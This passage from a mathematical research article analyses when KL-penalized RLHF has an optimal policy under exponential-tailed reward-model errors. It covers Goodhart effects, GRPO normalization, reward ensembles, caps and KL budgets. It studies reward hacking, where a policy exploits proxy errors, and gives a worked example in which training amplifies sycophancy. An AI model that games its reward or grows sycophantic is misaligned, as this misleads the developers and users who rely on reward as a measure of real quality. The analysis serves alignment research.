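In control theory, the threshold limits how cautious a decision-maker can be. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) studies a decision-maker who distrusts a probability model and plans against an imaginary opponent. The opponent changes the probabilities to make the outcome as bad as possible, subject to a penalty of θ times the relative entropy (another name for the KL divergence), discounted over time. The opponent's problem is the reward problem with losses in place of rewards and θ in place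 of β. Hansen and colleagues define a lower bound on θ, below which the opponent can push the objective to minus infinity. Control theorists call this bound the breakdown point.

Such a bound can arise even when all the randomness is Gaussian, if the losses are quadratic. The square of a Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ has an exponential tail with rate 1/(2σ²) and a = 1/2, so the critical coefficient is 2σ². A reward model whose score depended on the square of a Gaussian feature of the answer would have a threshold for the same reason.

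The effect also occurs with a penalty other than the KL divergence. *Mean-covariance turnpikes in Wasserstein distributionally robust linear-quadratic control* (2026) penalizes the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In its numerical example, a measure of how widely the system's state varies rose sharply as the penalty coefficient approached its threshold.

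## What happens to true utility near the threshold?

If the error X is independent of the true utility V, the average true utility keeps rising as β falls toward β_c. In most cases it approaches a finite limit while the average error grows without bound. For a Gaussian V with variance σ², that limit is λσ² above the base policy's average. If the error depends on the true utility, the average true utility can peak before the threshold and then fall, sometimes below the base policy's average.

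### Independent error

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(sU), where s = 1/β. Since U = V + X, this factor is exp(sV)·exp(sX). If V and X are independent under the base policy, they stay independent after tilting, and the tilt acts on each one separately. The average true utility is therefore

E[V] = E₀[V·exp(sV)] / E₀[exp(sV)].

The error does not appear in this formula. It matters only because it keeps s from rising above λ.

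Tilting a Gaussian V shifts its mean by σ²/β and leaves its variance unchanged. True utility therefore rises by σ²/β, which approaches λσ² as β approaches 1/λ. The table shows this for σ = λ = 1 and a V with mean zero under the base policy. It also splits the KL divergence into the parts from V and X, which add up to the total because V and X are independent.

| β | Average V | Average X | Nats spent on V | Nats spent on X |
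|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 11 | 0.41 | 7.6 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 101 | 0.49 | 95.4 |
| Limit at 1 | 1 | Infinite | 0.50 | Infinite |

At β = 1.01, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is 95.9 nats, almost all of which comes from increasing the error. A policy with the same divergence that increased only V would raise its average V to nearly 14.

The gain in V is proportional to 1/β, so it reaches half of its limit when β is twice β_c and 91 percent when β is 10 percent above β_c. Lowering β further adds very little true utility, although most of the growth in error happens in that range.

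An exponential error with rate λ has a standard deviation of 1/λ. The largest possible gain, measured in standard deviations of V, is therefore V's standard deviation divided by the error's. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of V's, the limit is 10 standard deviations.

In this model, the average of V never falls as s increases, because its rate of change equals the variance of V under the tilted policy, which can't be negative. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to Thomas and Kwa's 2023 work, proves a similar result for selection, showing that keeping only high-scoring outcomes never lowers the average of V when V is independent of the error. Under independence, then, optimization may fail to raise average true utility but can't lower it.

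Below β_c this protection disappears. Take σ = 1 and a policy that first shifts the average of V down by 10, which takes 50 nats, and then keeps only answers whose error exceeds t. Its score is

−10 − 50β + 1/λ + t·(1 − βλ),

which still grows without limit in t when βλ is below 1. A policy that shifts V up by 10 also has an unbounded score. An arbitrarily high score is then compatible with any average true utility.

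### When true utility has an exponential tail too

The Gaussian V has a lighter tail than the error. If V also has an exponential tail, the tail that decays more slowly sets the threshold. For pure exponentials with rates λ_V for V and λ_X for the error, the tilted averages are 1/(λ_V − s) and 1/(λ_X − s), so the one with the lower rate diverges first as s increases.

| Rates | Critical coefficient | Average V at the threshold | Average X at the threshold |
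|---|---|---|---|
| λ_V above λ_X | 1/λ_X | 1/(λ_V − λ_X) | Infinite |
| λ_V equal to λ_X | 1/λ_X | Infinite | Infinite |
| λ_V below λ_X | 1/λ_V | Infinite | 1/(λ_X − λ_V) |

With λ_V = 2 and λ_X = 1, the average true utility only doubles, from 0.5 to 1, as the KL penalty coefficient approaches the threshold. If the two rates are swapped, the average error doubles instead, and the average true utility grows without bound.

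In that second case, the loss of an optimal policy is harmless at first. For β between 1/λ_X and 1/λ_V, the variational bound applied to the error alone gives

E[X] − β·KL(π‖π0) ≤ β·log E₀[exp(X/β)],

and the right side is finite. A policy can therefore reach a very high score only by having a very high average V. Once β falls below 1/λ_X as well, error alone can produce unbounded scores.

When V and the error X have equal exponential tail rates, their averages both go to infinity at the threshold only if both distributions are steep. If V has density proportional to x^(−3)·exp(−λx) and X is a pure exponential with the same λ, the average of V stays finite while the average error diverges. If both are pure exponentials with equal rates, V and X each account for half of the gain in their sum.

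### Selecting high scores gives the same limit

Thomas and Kwa modeled optimization as keeping only the answers with U above a cutoff t. An answer with true utility v passes if its error exceeds t − v, so selection multiplies the base density of V at v by P(X > t − v). Dividing by the constant P(X > t) gives the relative weight

P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

For an exponential error, this equals exp(λv) when v is below t. A high cutoff therefore tilts V with strength λ, the same strength the optimal policy approaches at β_c. For a Gaussian V, the gain again tends to λσ².

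Under selection, average true utility V approaches its limit quickly as the cutoff rises. With σ = λ = 1, cutoffs of 1, 2 and 4 keep 46, 21 and 3 percent of the base policy's answers, and the average V among those answers is 0.66, 0.89 and 0.999. The cutoff at 4 has a KL divergence of 3.5 nats. A tilted policy with the same divergence has a higher average proxy reward (6.8 against 5.0) but a lower average V (0.83 against 0.999), because it puts more probability on extreme errors.

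For errors that are only approximately exponential, two conditions are enough. The first is that the relative weight tends to exp(λv) for every fixed v. *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* (2017) gives the standard definition of this class of distributions. An error with tail rate λ may not belong to the class. For instance, if the error takes only whole-number values, the weight depends on the fractional part of t, and the average of V can keep oscillating as the cutoff rises. The tilted policy avoids this problem because its average V depends on the error only through the range of allowed s.

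The second condition keeps rare, huge values of V from dominating the selected group. A finite mean for V and a finite E₀[exp(rV)] for some r above λ are sufficient. Then P(U > t)/P(X > t) tends to E₀[exp(λV)]. This is the logarithmic form of Breiman's lemma, which *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions* (2018) uses. That paper also quotes Cline and Pakes's result for when the tails of V and X are proportional. The limit then gains a second term, for answers that pass because of a high V. But the result requires E₀[exp(λX)] to be finite, which excludes the pure exponential. *Lower limits and equivalences for convolution tails* notes that the ratio goes to infinity for two pure exponentials with equal rates. The average of V in the selected group also goes to infinity in that case.

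*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) covers the special case where V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential and independent of V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the average of V stops changing once the cutoff passes 1, and their formula for this plateau is the λ-tilted mean of a uniform variable. For λ = 10 the plateau is 0.90, and keeping the top 10 percent of scores is enough to reach it. For λ = 1 it is 0.58, barely above the unselected average of 0.5. On the plateau, V and U have zero correlation among the selected answers. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, meaning that more optimization neither helps nor harms the goal.

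### Between no gain and unlimited gain

The same weight explains why Kwa and colleagues obtained opposite results in their Theorems 5 and 6, and why the exponential case falls between them. The result depends on how much the error's tail drops over one unit of reward.

| Error tail | P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to | Average V as the cutoff rises |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier than exponential (Theorem 5) | 1 | Returns to the base average |
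| Exponential | exp(−λ) | Tends to the λ-tilted average |
| Lighter than exponential (Theorem 6) | 0 | Grows without limit, if V has no upper bound |

Theorem 5 also requires the tail of V to be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. Its proof uses a range of V around zero that widens as the cutoff rises, but across which the error's tail stays practically flat. Selection therefore barely changes the distribution of V within that range. An exponential tail has no such range because it falls by a factor of exp(λ) over every unit.

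The proof of Theorem 6 fixes a level k and compares two groups among the selected answers: those with V below k and those with V above k + 1. The ratio of the first group to the second is at most

[P(X > t − k) / P(X > t − k − 1)] / P(V > k + 1).

If the error has a light enough tail, the term in brackets goes to zero, so answers with V below k disappear from the selection, however high k is. If the error is exponential, the term stays at exp(−λ), and these low-value answers keep a fixed share of the selection.

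Kwa and colleagues also simulated the process by drawing up to 65,536 samples and keeping the one with the highest U. V rose throughout when the error was normal, but it rose and then declined when the error was lognormal or Student-t and V was heavy-tailed. They did not test an exponential error.

### A check of Theorem 4

By Theorem 4, the optimal policy's average V under a KL penalty goes to infinity as β falls to zero. The published statement assumes that V and X are both light-tailed, V has no upper bound and U has a continuous distribution. It omits independence, but the surrounding text makes clear that the theorem also requires it.

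The abstract's claim that weaker penalties achieve "arbitrarily high utility" when the error is light-tailed holds for Gaussian error but not for exponential error. With exponential error, no optimal policy exists once β falls to 1/λ, and by that point a Gaussian V has gained only λσ².

The gap is in the first line of the proof, which writes down a tilted optimal policy for every β. The proof has a second problem, which affects Gaussian error too. It splits the optimal policy's answers at the median of U and derives

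E[V] ≥ ½·E[V | U below the median] + ½·E[V].

The proof then takes the last term to be infinite, but that term is half of the quantity that the theorem is supposed to show diverges. Rearranged, the inequality shows only that the average V is at least as high as the average V among answers below the median.

The result itself is correct under a stronger assumption, and a short argument proves it. Suppose V and X are independent and Z(s) is finite for every s. The function log E₀[exp(sV)] is convex in s and equals zero at s = 0, so its slope at s is at least its value divided by s. The slope is the optimal policy's average V. Also, for any level k, E₀[exp(sV)] is at least exp(sk)·P(V > k). Combining these gives

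E[V] ≥ k + log P(V > k)/s.

As s grows, the last term vanishes, so the average V eventually exceeds any number below k. Since V has no upper bound, k can be as large as we like. With an exponential error, s cannot exceed λ, so the last term never vanishes.

### When the error depends on true utility

An early reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's 2023 work called independence implausible, arguing that a proxy usually fails because it tracks the goal only in ordinary situations. For example, smiles normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. Similarly, a skilled judge can normally rate a research plan, but not one written to manipulate the judge.

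Another commenter asked when such an assumption would realistically hold. The authors answered that some features of a plan raise its rating because they make it better, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise it without improving the plan. They thought treating the two as independent and additive was reasonable in a toy model, though probably wrong in practice. They later added that whatever produces a huge error, such as tricking the rater into typing an enormous number, need not affect V much.

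This makes a fair case for independence among ordinary answers. Near the threshold, though, the answers with extreme errors matter most, and nothing in the argument shows that their true utility is typical. In general, the optimal policy multiplies the base density of V at v by

exp(sv) · E₀[exp(sX) | V = v].

Under independence, the second factor is the same for every v. If the error depends on v, the factor can become infinite for some values of v and stay finite for others as s approaches λ. The policy then concentrates on the values of v where the error's tail decays most slowly, whether those values are good or bad.

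Making the error smaller can reduce true utility, V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard Gaussian. The error is Gaussian with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero for every V. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, raising the score cutoff would increase average V without limit. In their example, average V stays bounded because high scores come almost entirely from answers with V between −1 and 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1. As the cutoff rises, the Gaussian tail increasingly favors larger V within that range, so V concentrates near 1.

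An example with exponential error shows the effect under a KL penalty. Let V again be a standard Gaussian. For some values of V, the error is an exponential random variable with rate 1, minus its mean of 1. For the rest, the error is zero. The critical coefficient is 1 in every column of the table.

| β | Average V, exponential error for all V | Only for V between −1 and 1 | Only for V below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
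| 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Limit at 1 | 1 | 0.28 | −0.53 |

In both dependent cases, true utility peaks while the coefficient is still well above the threshold, then declines as the coefficient falls toward the threshold. If only the bad answers have errors, the policy ends up worse than the base policy, whose average V is zero. The error averages zero at every value of V, so a developer who checked only for average bias would find nothing wrong.

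El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage from selection can be unlimited. In their construction, V has an exponential lower tail, and the error follows a power law whose tail becomes heavier as V falls. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every V, yet the average V goes to minus infinity as selection for high scores becomes stronger.

Exponential errors can also drive average true utility V down without limit under selection, but they don't always do so under a KL penalty. Suppose −V is exponential with rate 1 and, given V = v, the error is exponential with rate 1 + 1/(1 − v). The error's tail decays more slowly as v falls, but its rate always stays above 1. As β falls to the threshold at 1, the optimal policy's average V rises from −1 to −0.6. Selecting outputs whose proxy reward (V plus error) exceeds a cutoff t instead gives an average V of roughly −√(t/2), which falls without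 limit as t rises. The KL penalty and selection give the same limiting average V when the error is independent of V, but this example shows that they can differ when it is not.

### Recent results on dependent errors

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, set out to formalize Goodhart's law without independence. Correlated Gaussians are the easiest case to work out. If V and X are jointly Gaussian, the optimal policy raises the average of V by (σ² + Cov(V, X))/β. Adding an independent exponential error creates a threshold, at which the gain is

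λ·(σ² + Cov(V, X)).

With zero covariance, this reduces to the earlier λσ². If the covariance is below −σ², optimization lowers true utility at every β, and the threshold only limits the size of the drop.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula that covers any bounded trait of an answer. They apply it to agreement with a user's false belief. The optimal policy changes the average of a trait g by

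Cov₀(g, exp(sU)) / Z(s),

where Cov₀ is the covariance under the base policy. When the penalty is strong, this is approximately s times the covariance of g with U. A yes-or-no trait then becomes more common if answers that have it earn a higher reward on average. As the penalty weakens, a few answers with extreme rewards can reverse the direction.

An exponential tail makes this reversal complete. Suppose 1 percent of the base policy's answers are sycophantic, with a reward of −2 plus an exponential of rate 1, and the rest have a standard Gaussian reward. The sycophantic answers have a lower average reward, −1 compared with 0. As β decreases, their share first falls and is 0.65 percent at β = 2. It later rises to 1.2 percent at β = 1.1, 8 percent at 1.01 and 45 percent at 1.001, and approaches 100 percent as β approaches the threshold of 1. A developer who tested for sycophancy only at β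 = 2 would therefore conclude that training reduces it.

Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that the reward often favored agreement, which led to behavioral drift in every configuration they considered. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) proves that if the reward equals the probability that an answer is acceptable, a KL-penalized policy is at least as good as the base policy at every coefficient. He also warns that training can amplify the error when the reward departs from true quality.

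An error can also slow training without changing which answer is best. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy in small steps toward higher reward. If a bad answer's proxy reward lies between the policy's current average and the reward of the best answer, the policy can stall near the bad answer and improve slowly. Formulas for the optimal policy do not capture this delay.

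Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that true performance fell as the KL divergence grew is also evidence that the error depends on true utility. An independent Gaussian or exponential error produces no such decline, either under the tilted policy or as the cutoff rises. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed rewards in the open models they tested, and they think dependence explains the decline, perhaps because answers with large errors have features that people dislike. They also allow that the reward models in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors, which can produce a decline under selection even when the error is independent.

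## Why does rescaling the reward move the threshold?

Multiplying the reward by a positive number c divides its tail rate λ by c, so the critical coefficient changes from 1/λ to c/λ. Whether an optimal policy exists depends on the product βλ, which has no units and must exceed 1 for a pure exponential. A reward model's scale depends on how developers trained it and processed its output, so a β that gives an optimal policy with one reward model can fail to give one with another.

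### Only the product βλ matters

The probability that cX exceeds x is the probability that X exceeds x/c, which falls roughly like exp(−(λ/c)x). The objective leads to the same conclusion without any mention of tails:

E[cU] − β·KL(π‖π0) = c·(E[U] − (β/c)·KL(π‖π0)).

The factor c in front does not affect which policy is best, so training on cU with coefficient β is the same problem as training on U with coefficient β/c.

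For a pure exponential reward with λ = 2, the critical coefficient is 0.5, and at β = 0.8 the optimal policy raises the average reward from 0.5 to 1.33. Doubling every reward keeps the ranking of the answers, but it lowers λ to 1 and raises the critical coefficient to 1, so no optimal policy exists at β = 0.8. Doubling β to 1.6 as well restores the original optimal policy. If β stays at 0.8, multiplying the original rewards by 1.6 or more removes the optimum. For a Gaussian reward, doubling the reward at a fixed β only doubles the tilt.

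Adding a constant to the reward does not move the threshold, because it adds the same amount to every policy's score. This holds even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

### The unit of a learned reward

The Bradley–Terry model of preferences sets the unit of reward in most reward models. It gives each answer a positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks one answer over another is that answer's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. As Lambert explains, the reward is the logarithm of this strength. The probability therefore depends only on d, the answer's reward minus the other's, and equals 1/(1 + exp(−d)). An answer has a 73 percent chance of being picked if its reward is higher by 1, and an 88 percent chance if it is higher by 2.

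If the reward has an exponential tail with rate λ, the strength has a power-law tail that falls roughly like x^(−λ). At β = 1, Z(1/β) is the average strength under the base policy, which is infinite when λ is below 1.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a more general model that applies the logistic function to a quality difference divided by a noise scale, so a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a quality difference equal to the noise scale. If a second group of judges is twice as noisy, the same quality differences produce reward differences half as large, so λ doubles and the critical coefficient halves.

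The length of training also affects the reward's scale. Once a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by a number above 1 always lowers its loss, so the scale can keep growing until regularization or the end of training stops it. Two models that rank answers identically may therefore have different values of λ. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a correct ranking is enough for picking out the better response. Training with a KL penalty also depends on the scale, which determines how far the policy moves.

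The same β can therefore be above the threshold for one reward model and below it for another. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation helps, but the thresholds can still differ, because the standard deviation mostly reflects ordinary answers and λ reflects extreme ones. Suppose a reward is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, except that one answer in a thousand also gets an exponential error with rate 0.2. The error raises the standard deviation by only about 2 percent, but it raises the critical coefficient from 0 to 5, or to 4.9 after dividing by the standard deviation.

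### Dividing by the standard deviation during training

Many recent training methods do this division automatically. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces each answer. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that shifting or rescaling the rewards doesn't change these advantages.

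The effect on the threshold depends on when developers measure the standard deviation. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) measures each reward's scale once, on samples from the model before reinforcement learning, and then keeps it fixed. A pure exponential reward has a standard deviation of 1/λ, so dividing by it gives the reward a tail rate of 1. The threshold remains, but at β = 1 for every λ.

GRPO keeps recomputing the standard deviation as the policy changes. Vojnovic and Yun show that, for very large groups, the reward term becomes the gain in average reward divided by the current standard deviation σ. In the original units of reward, the penalty coefficient is then βσ. As the policy moves into the tail, σ grows and the penalty grows with it. For a pure exponential reward, a policy with tilt s has σ = 1/(λ − s). If training takes small steps, it settles where

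s = 1/(βσ) = (λ − s)/β, which gives s = λ/(1 + β).

This tilt is below λ for every positive β, so the threshold disappears. The average reward ends up 1 + 1/β times its starting value. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in Hugging Face's TRL library, that factor is 26 and the KL divergence is 21.7 nats.

The calculation assumes the usual KL divergence, but GRPO's penalty is slightly different. Vojnovic and Yun show that at a stationary policy, where training has settled, it acts like the reverse divergence KL(π0‖π). That divergence increases very little when a policy gives rare, extreme answers more often. Giving answers above a cutoff t an extra 1 percent of the time adds only about 0.01 nats, however high t is. With this penalty, an unbounded reward and infinitely large groups, no β would give an optimum.

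Real groups are small, which limits the advantages. In a group of G answers, no reward can be more than √(G − 1) standard deviations from the group's average. In a group of eight, even an answer with a reward of one million therefore has an advantage of at most 2.65. In a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the reward difference. Scores built from these advantages are bounded at every β.

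The division also changes where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that include a bonus for diverse answers. In that setting, the division moved the predicted end point by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

This applies when the KL penalty stays outside the division. Some developers subtract the penalty from the reward and then divide the total, which scales both parts by the same factor. For a single prompt, only the ordinary tilted policy gives every answer the same total, so the threshold stays at 1/λ. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that the two placements are not equivalent and argues for keeping the penalty separate.

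Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the balance between reward and penalty. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a planner for vehicle trajectories, has rewards between 0 and 1. Their standard deviation is at most 1/2, so the division at least doubles them. *Plan-R1* had tuned β with this amplification in place, so when it dropped the division, it had to divide the rewards by a constant instead to keep the KL penalty from dominating. With a KL penalty, dividing the reward by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by that constant, so the appendix's statement that the constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged is true only for the reward term alone.

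### Sums and ensembles

Developers often add several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Suppose the errors X_i are independent, with tail rates λ_i and positive weights w_i. The moment-generating function of the weighted sum is the product of the separate ones, each evaluated at s·w_i. It is finite only if s·w_i is small enough for every error, so the critical coefficient is

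β_c = the largest w_i/λ_i.

Suppose helpfulness has weight 1 and λ = 2, and safety has weight 0.3 and λ = 1. Their ratios of weight to λ are 0.5 and 0.3, and the threshold is the larger ratio, 0.5. Raising the safety weight to 0.8 raises the safety ratio to 0.8, which becomes the new threshold. A reward with a negative weight contributes through its lower tail instead of its upper tail.

The standard deviation of a sum of rewards depends on all their variances and covariances. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that one reward with a large scale can dominate GRPO's denominator. Such a reward need not affect the raw threshold. For example, adding an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation 3 to an exponential one with λ = 1 leaves the critical coefficient at 1. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation under the base policy, which is now 3.16, lowers the critical coefficient to 0.32. *GDPO*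 (2026) normalizes each reward separately before adding them, which prevents one reward's scale from hiding the others.

Averaging k reward models with independent errors of rate λ gives each error a weight of 1/k, so the critical coefficient falls from 1/λ to 1/(kλ). The error's standard deviation falls only by a factor of √k. Taking the lowest of the k scores lowers the threshold by the same factor as averaging, because the smallest of k independent exponential errors has rate kλ.

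Averaging reward models does not lower the critical coefficient if their errors are fully correlated, and it helps only up to a point if the errors are partly shared. For example, suppose each error is the sum of a shared part with tail rate 4 and a private part with tail rate 1. Averaging k models then gives a critical coefficient of 1/k or 1/4, whichever is larger, so adding a fifth model does not lower it further.

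A low correlation between reward models' errors does not guarantee that averaging the models lowers the threshold. If k errors are identical 1 percent of the time and independent otherwise, their correlation is only 0.01, but the average has the same critical coefficient as a single model. This is because the average's moment-generating function is at least 1 percent of a single error's, so it is infinite wherever the single error's is. An ensemble therefore lowers the threshold only if its members do not fail together on the same extreme answers. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that earlier research found correlated errors can persist in reward-model ensembles.

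### Many prompts and one coefficient

The prompt with the smallest λ sets the threshold, so using a single β for all prompts can be a poor compromise. Suppose 99 prompts have exponential rewards with λ = 4 and one has λ = 0.5. The critical coefficient is 2, although 0.25 would do for the other 99. At β = 2.2, training raises the average reward by 13 percent on the 99 prompts and multiplies it by 11 on the remaining one. With infinitely many prompts whose λ values come arbitrarily close to zero, no β is large enough.

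Dividing rewards by each prompt's own standard deviation puts prompts on the same scale. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates the effect under a strong penalty, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the initial policy answers correctly with probability p, the optimal policy's divergence from it is about p(1 − p)/(2β²) for raw rewards. The divergence is therefore about 25 times as large for a question with p = 0.5 as for one with p = 0.01. After the division, it is about 1/(2β²) for both.

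Dividing by the standard deviation to equalize reward scales is not always desirable. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that the division gives extra weight to questions that are almost always or almost never answered correctly, and proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant without it. In *Plan-R1*, groups that contained unsafe trajectories had more varied rewards, so the division reduced those groups' influence. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the handling of the standard deviation as the main difference between the three methods.

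The R1-Zero study also sets β to zero, on the grounds that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy moves. The checker's rewards are only 0 or 1, so they have no tail and there is no threshold for β. With an unbounded learned reward, the objective would have no optimum at β = 0, whatever the shape of the reward's tail.

### Caps and sigmoids

Capping the reward removes the threshold because Z(s) is then finite for every s. If the cap is high, the policy can still change quickly near the old threshold.

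*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes a smoother option, subtracting a reference reward and taking the logarithm of the logistic function of the difference. The result is the log-probability that the answer beats a reference answer, so it is never above zero. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. With β = 1, training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10 with raw rewards and about 1.01 with transformed rewards. Sums of transformed rewards are also never above zero, so combining several does not reintroduce the threshold.

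Fu and colleagues compared several such changes by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those from before reinforcement learning, after adjusting for length. A value of 50 means no improvement.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1 |
| Standardized with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 |
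| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 |
| Log of the logistic function | 47.6 |
| Rescaled with the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| Logistic function of the centered reward | 70.8 |

Standardizing only shifts and rescales the reward, so it doesn't change the shape of the tail. Clipping also failed, perhaps because its limits depend on a running average and can rise with the policy's rewards. The log transformation has no upper tail, yet it still ended slightly below 50, so a policy can exploit a reward's errors even without unbounded scores.

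The two most successful methods also compress the reward into the range 0 to 1. At a given β, a smaller reward scale makes the penalty stronger relative to the reward, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the bound and the scale. In the same study, raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate.

Capping the reward introduces error when extreme rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If developers clip its reward, the agent can get the same reward for a large gain as for an enormous one, and for a large loss as for a ruinous one. They contrast this with Atari games, where researchers clip changes in the score to between −1 and 1. In the notation used here, a cap on U limits the credit for V as well as for X.

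### Powers of the reward

Raising a reward to a power keeps the ranking of positive rewards but changes the kind of tail. Squaring a Gaussian reward gives it an exponential tail, as with the quadratic losses in control theory. If Z is a standard Gaussian variable, the tail of cZ² has rate 1/(2c), so the critical coefficient is 2c. Higher powers produce heavy tails. The table gives the critical coefficient after each change. Negative rewards keep their sign when raised to a power.

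| Change to the reward | Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Exponential, rate λ |
|---|---|---|
| None, or adding a constant | 0 | 1/λ |
| Multiplying by c | 0 | c/λ |
| Square root | 0 | 0 |
| Square | 2 | Infinite |
| Cube | Infinite | Infinite |
| Cap | 0 | 0 |

Taking the square root of an exponential-tailed reward removes the threshold without capping the reward. Answers keep the same ranking, but the tail now falls off like a Gaussian's.

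To create heavy tails, Zhang and colleagues raised the scores of a small reward model to the power κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10, keeping each score's sign. They then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the results, with a penalty coefficient of 1 throughout. A stronger reward model, not used in training, supplied a "gold" score as a stand-in for true utility. With a KL penalty and κ above 1, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its start, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. With penalties based on Rényi divergences, which penalize large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL does, the gold score typically rose and leveled off.

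These runs show that raising a reward to a power can turn it from fairly harmless to damaging without changing its ranking. They do not test the exponential threshold, because a Gaussian reward gets an exponential tail at κ = 2 and the experiments skip from κ = 1 to κ = 6. The powers also change the reward's scale. With κ = 8, a reward of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a reward of 2 becomes 256, so at a fixed β the penalty is far weaker relative to high scores, regardless of the tail's shape.

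Zhang and colleagues trained with GRPO, using four answers per prompt. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, no answer can have an advantage above √3, or about 1.73, however extreme its reward. A high power would then act mainly by making the most extreme answer in each group stand out from the other three.

To confirm that the powers had made the tails heavier, Zhang and colleagues estimated the moment-generating function from samples. At κ = 8 and s = −0.4, the function was about 3.2 million times as large as it was for the original reward. But a negative s measures the tail of very low rewards, and the threshold depends on very high ones. In a second set of runs, they added heavy-tailed noise to the reward, but the settings they list for those runs cover only Rényi penalties, not the KL penalty.

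One could test the exponential case directly by standardizing an approximately Gaussian reward once, squaring it while keeping its sign, and training at several values of β above and below 2, without GRPO's division by the group standard deviation.

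## Does a fixed KL budget or best-of-n avoid the threshold?

A fixed KL budget, which limits the divergence to d nats instead of penalizing each nat by β, keeps the highest achievable average of an exponential-tailed proxy reward finite for every d. Best-of-n, which draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, also gives a finite average for every n. But a KL budget still lets the proxy reward grow by about 1/λ per nat, and the budget does not determine whether true utility rises or falls.

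### The best average under a budget

For any policy with a KL divergence of at most d, the variational bound gives

E[U] ≤ (d + log Z(s))/s

for every tilt strength s with finite Z(s). A single such s is enough to limit the average reward, and an exponential tail allows every s below λ. The tightest limit comes from minimizing the right side over s. In finance this minimum is the entropic value-at-risk, a measure of how bad losses could be. Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions*, derived formulas for it under several distributions, including the exponential. Their 95 percent confidence level corresponds to a budget of −log 0.05, or 3.0 nats.

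For the pure exponential, a tilted policy reaches the limit. Its average m is the larger solution of

λm − 1 − log(λm) = d.

The smaller solution is the lowest average the same budget allows. Mishura and colleagues write the larger solution as −W₋₁(−exp(−1 − d))/λ, where W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert function, the inverse of x·exp(x).

This tilted policy is also optimal for one penalty coefficient, the implied β. The table uses λ = 1 and compares the exponential reward with a Gaussian reward of the same mean and variance.

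| Budget (nats) | Best average, exponential | Implied β | Best average, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 2.94 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 3.15 | 1.47 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 13.6 | 1.08 | 5.47 |
| 100 | 105.7 | 1.01 | 15.1 |

Rearranging the equation gives m = (1 + d + log(λm))/λ. A policy that keeps only answers above a cutoff has an average of (1 + d)/λ at the same divergence, so the optimal policy improves on it by only log(λm)/λ. The implied β is also the rate at which the best average grows with the budget. As the budget grows, β falls toward 1/λ but never reaches it.

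A fixed KL budget also removes the problem of reward scale, because doubling every reward doubles the best average reward and the implied β but doesn't change the best policy.

An optimal policy still may not exist. For the earlier density proportional to x⁻³·exp(−x), the tilted policies reach a divergence of at most 0.48 nats. With a budget of 10 nats, other policies can get arbitrarily close to an average of 11.5 but cannot reach it.

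### The contrast with heavy tails

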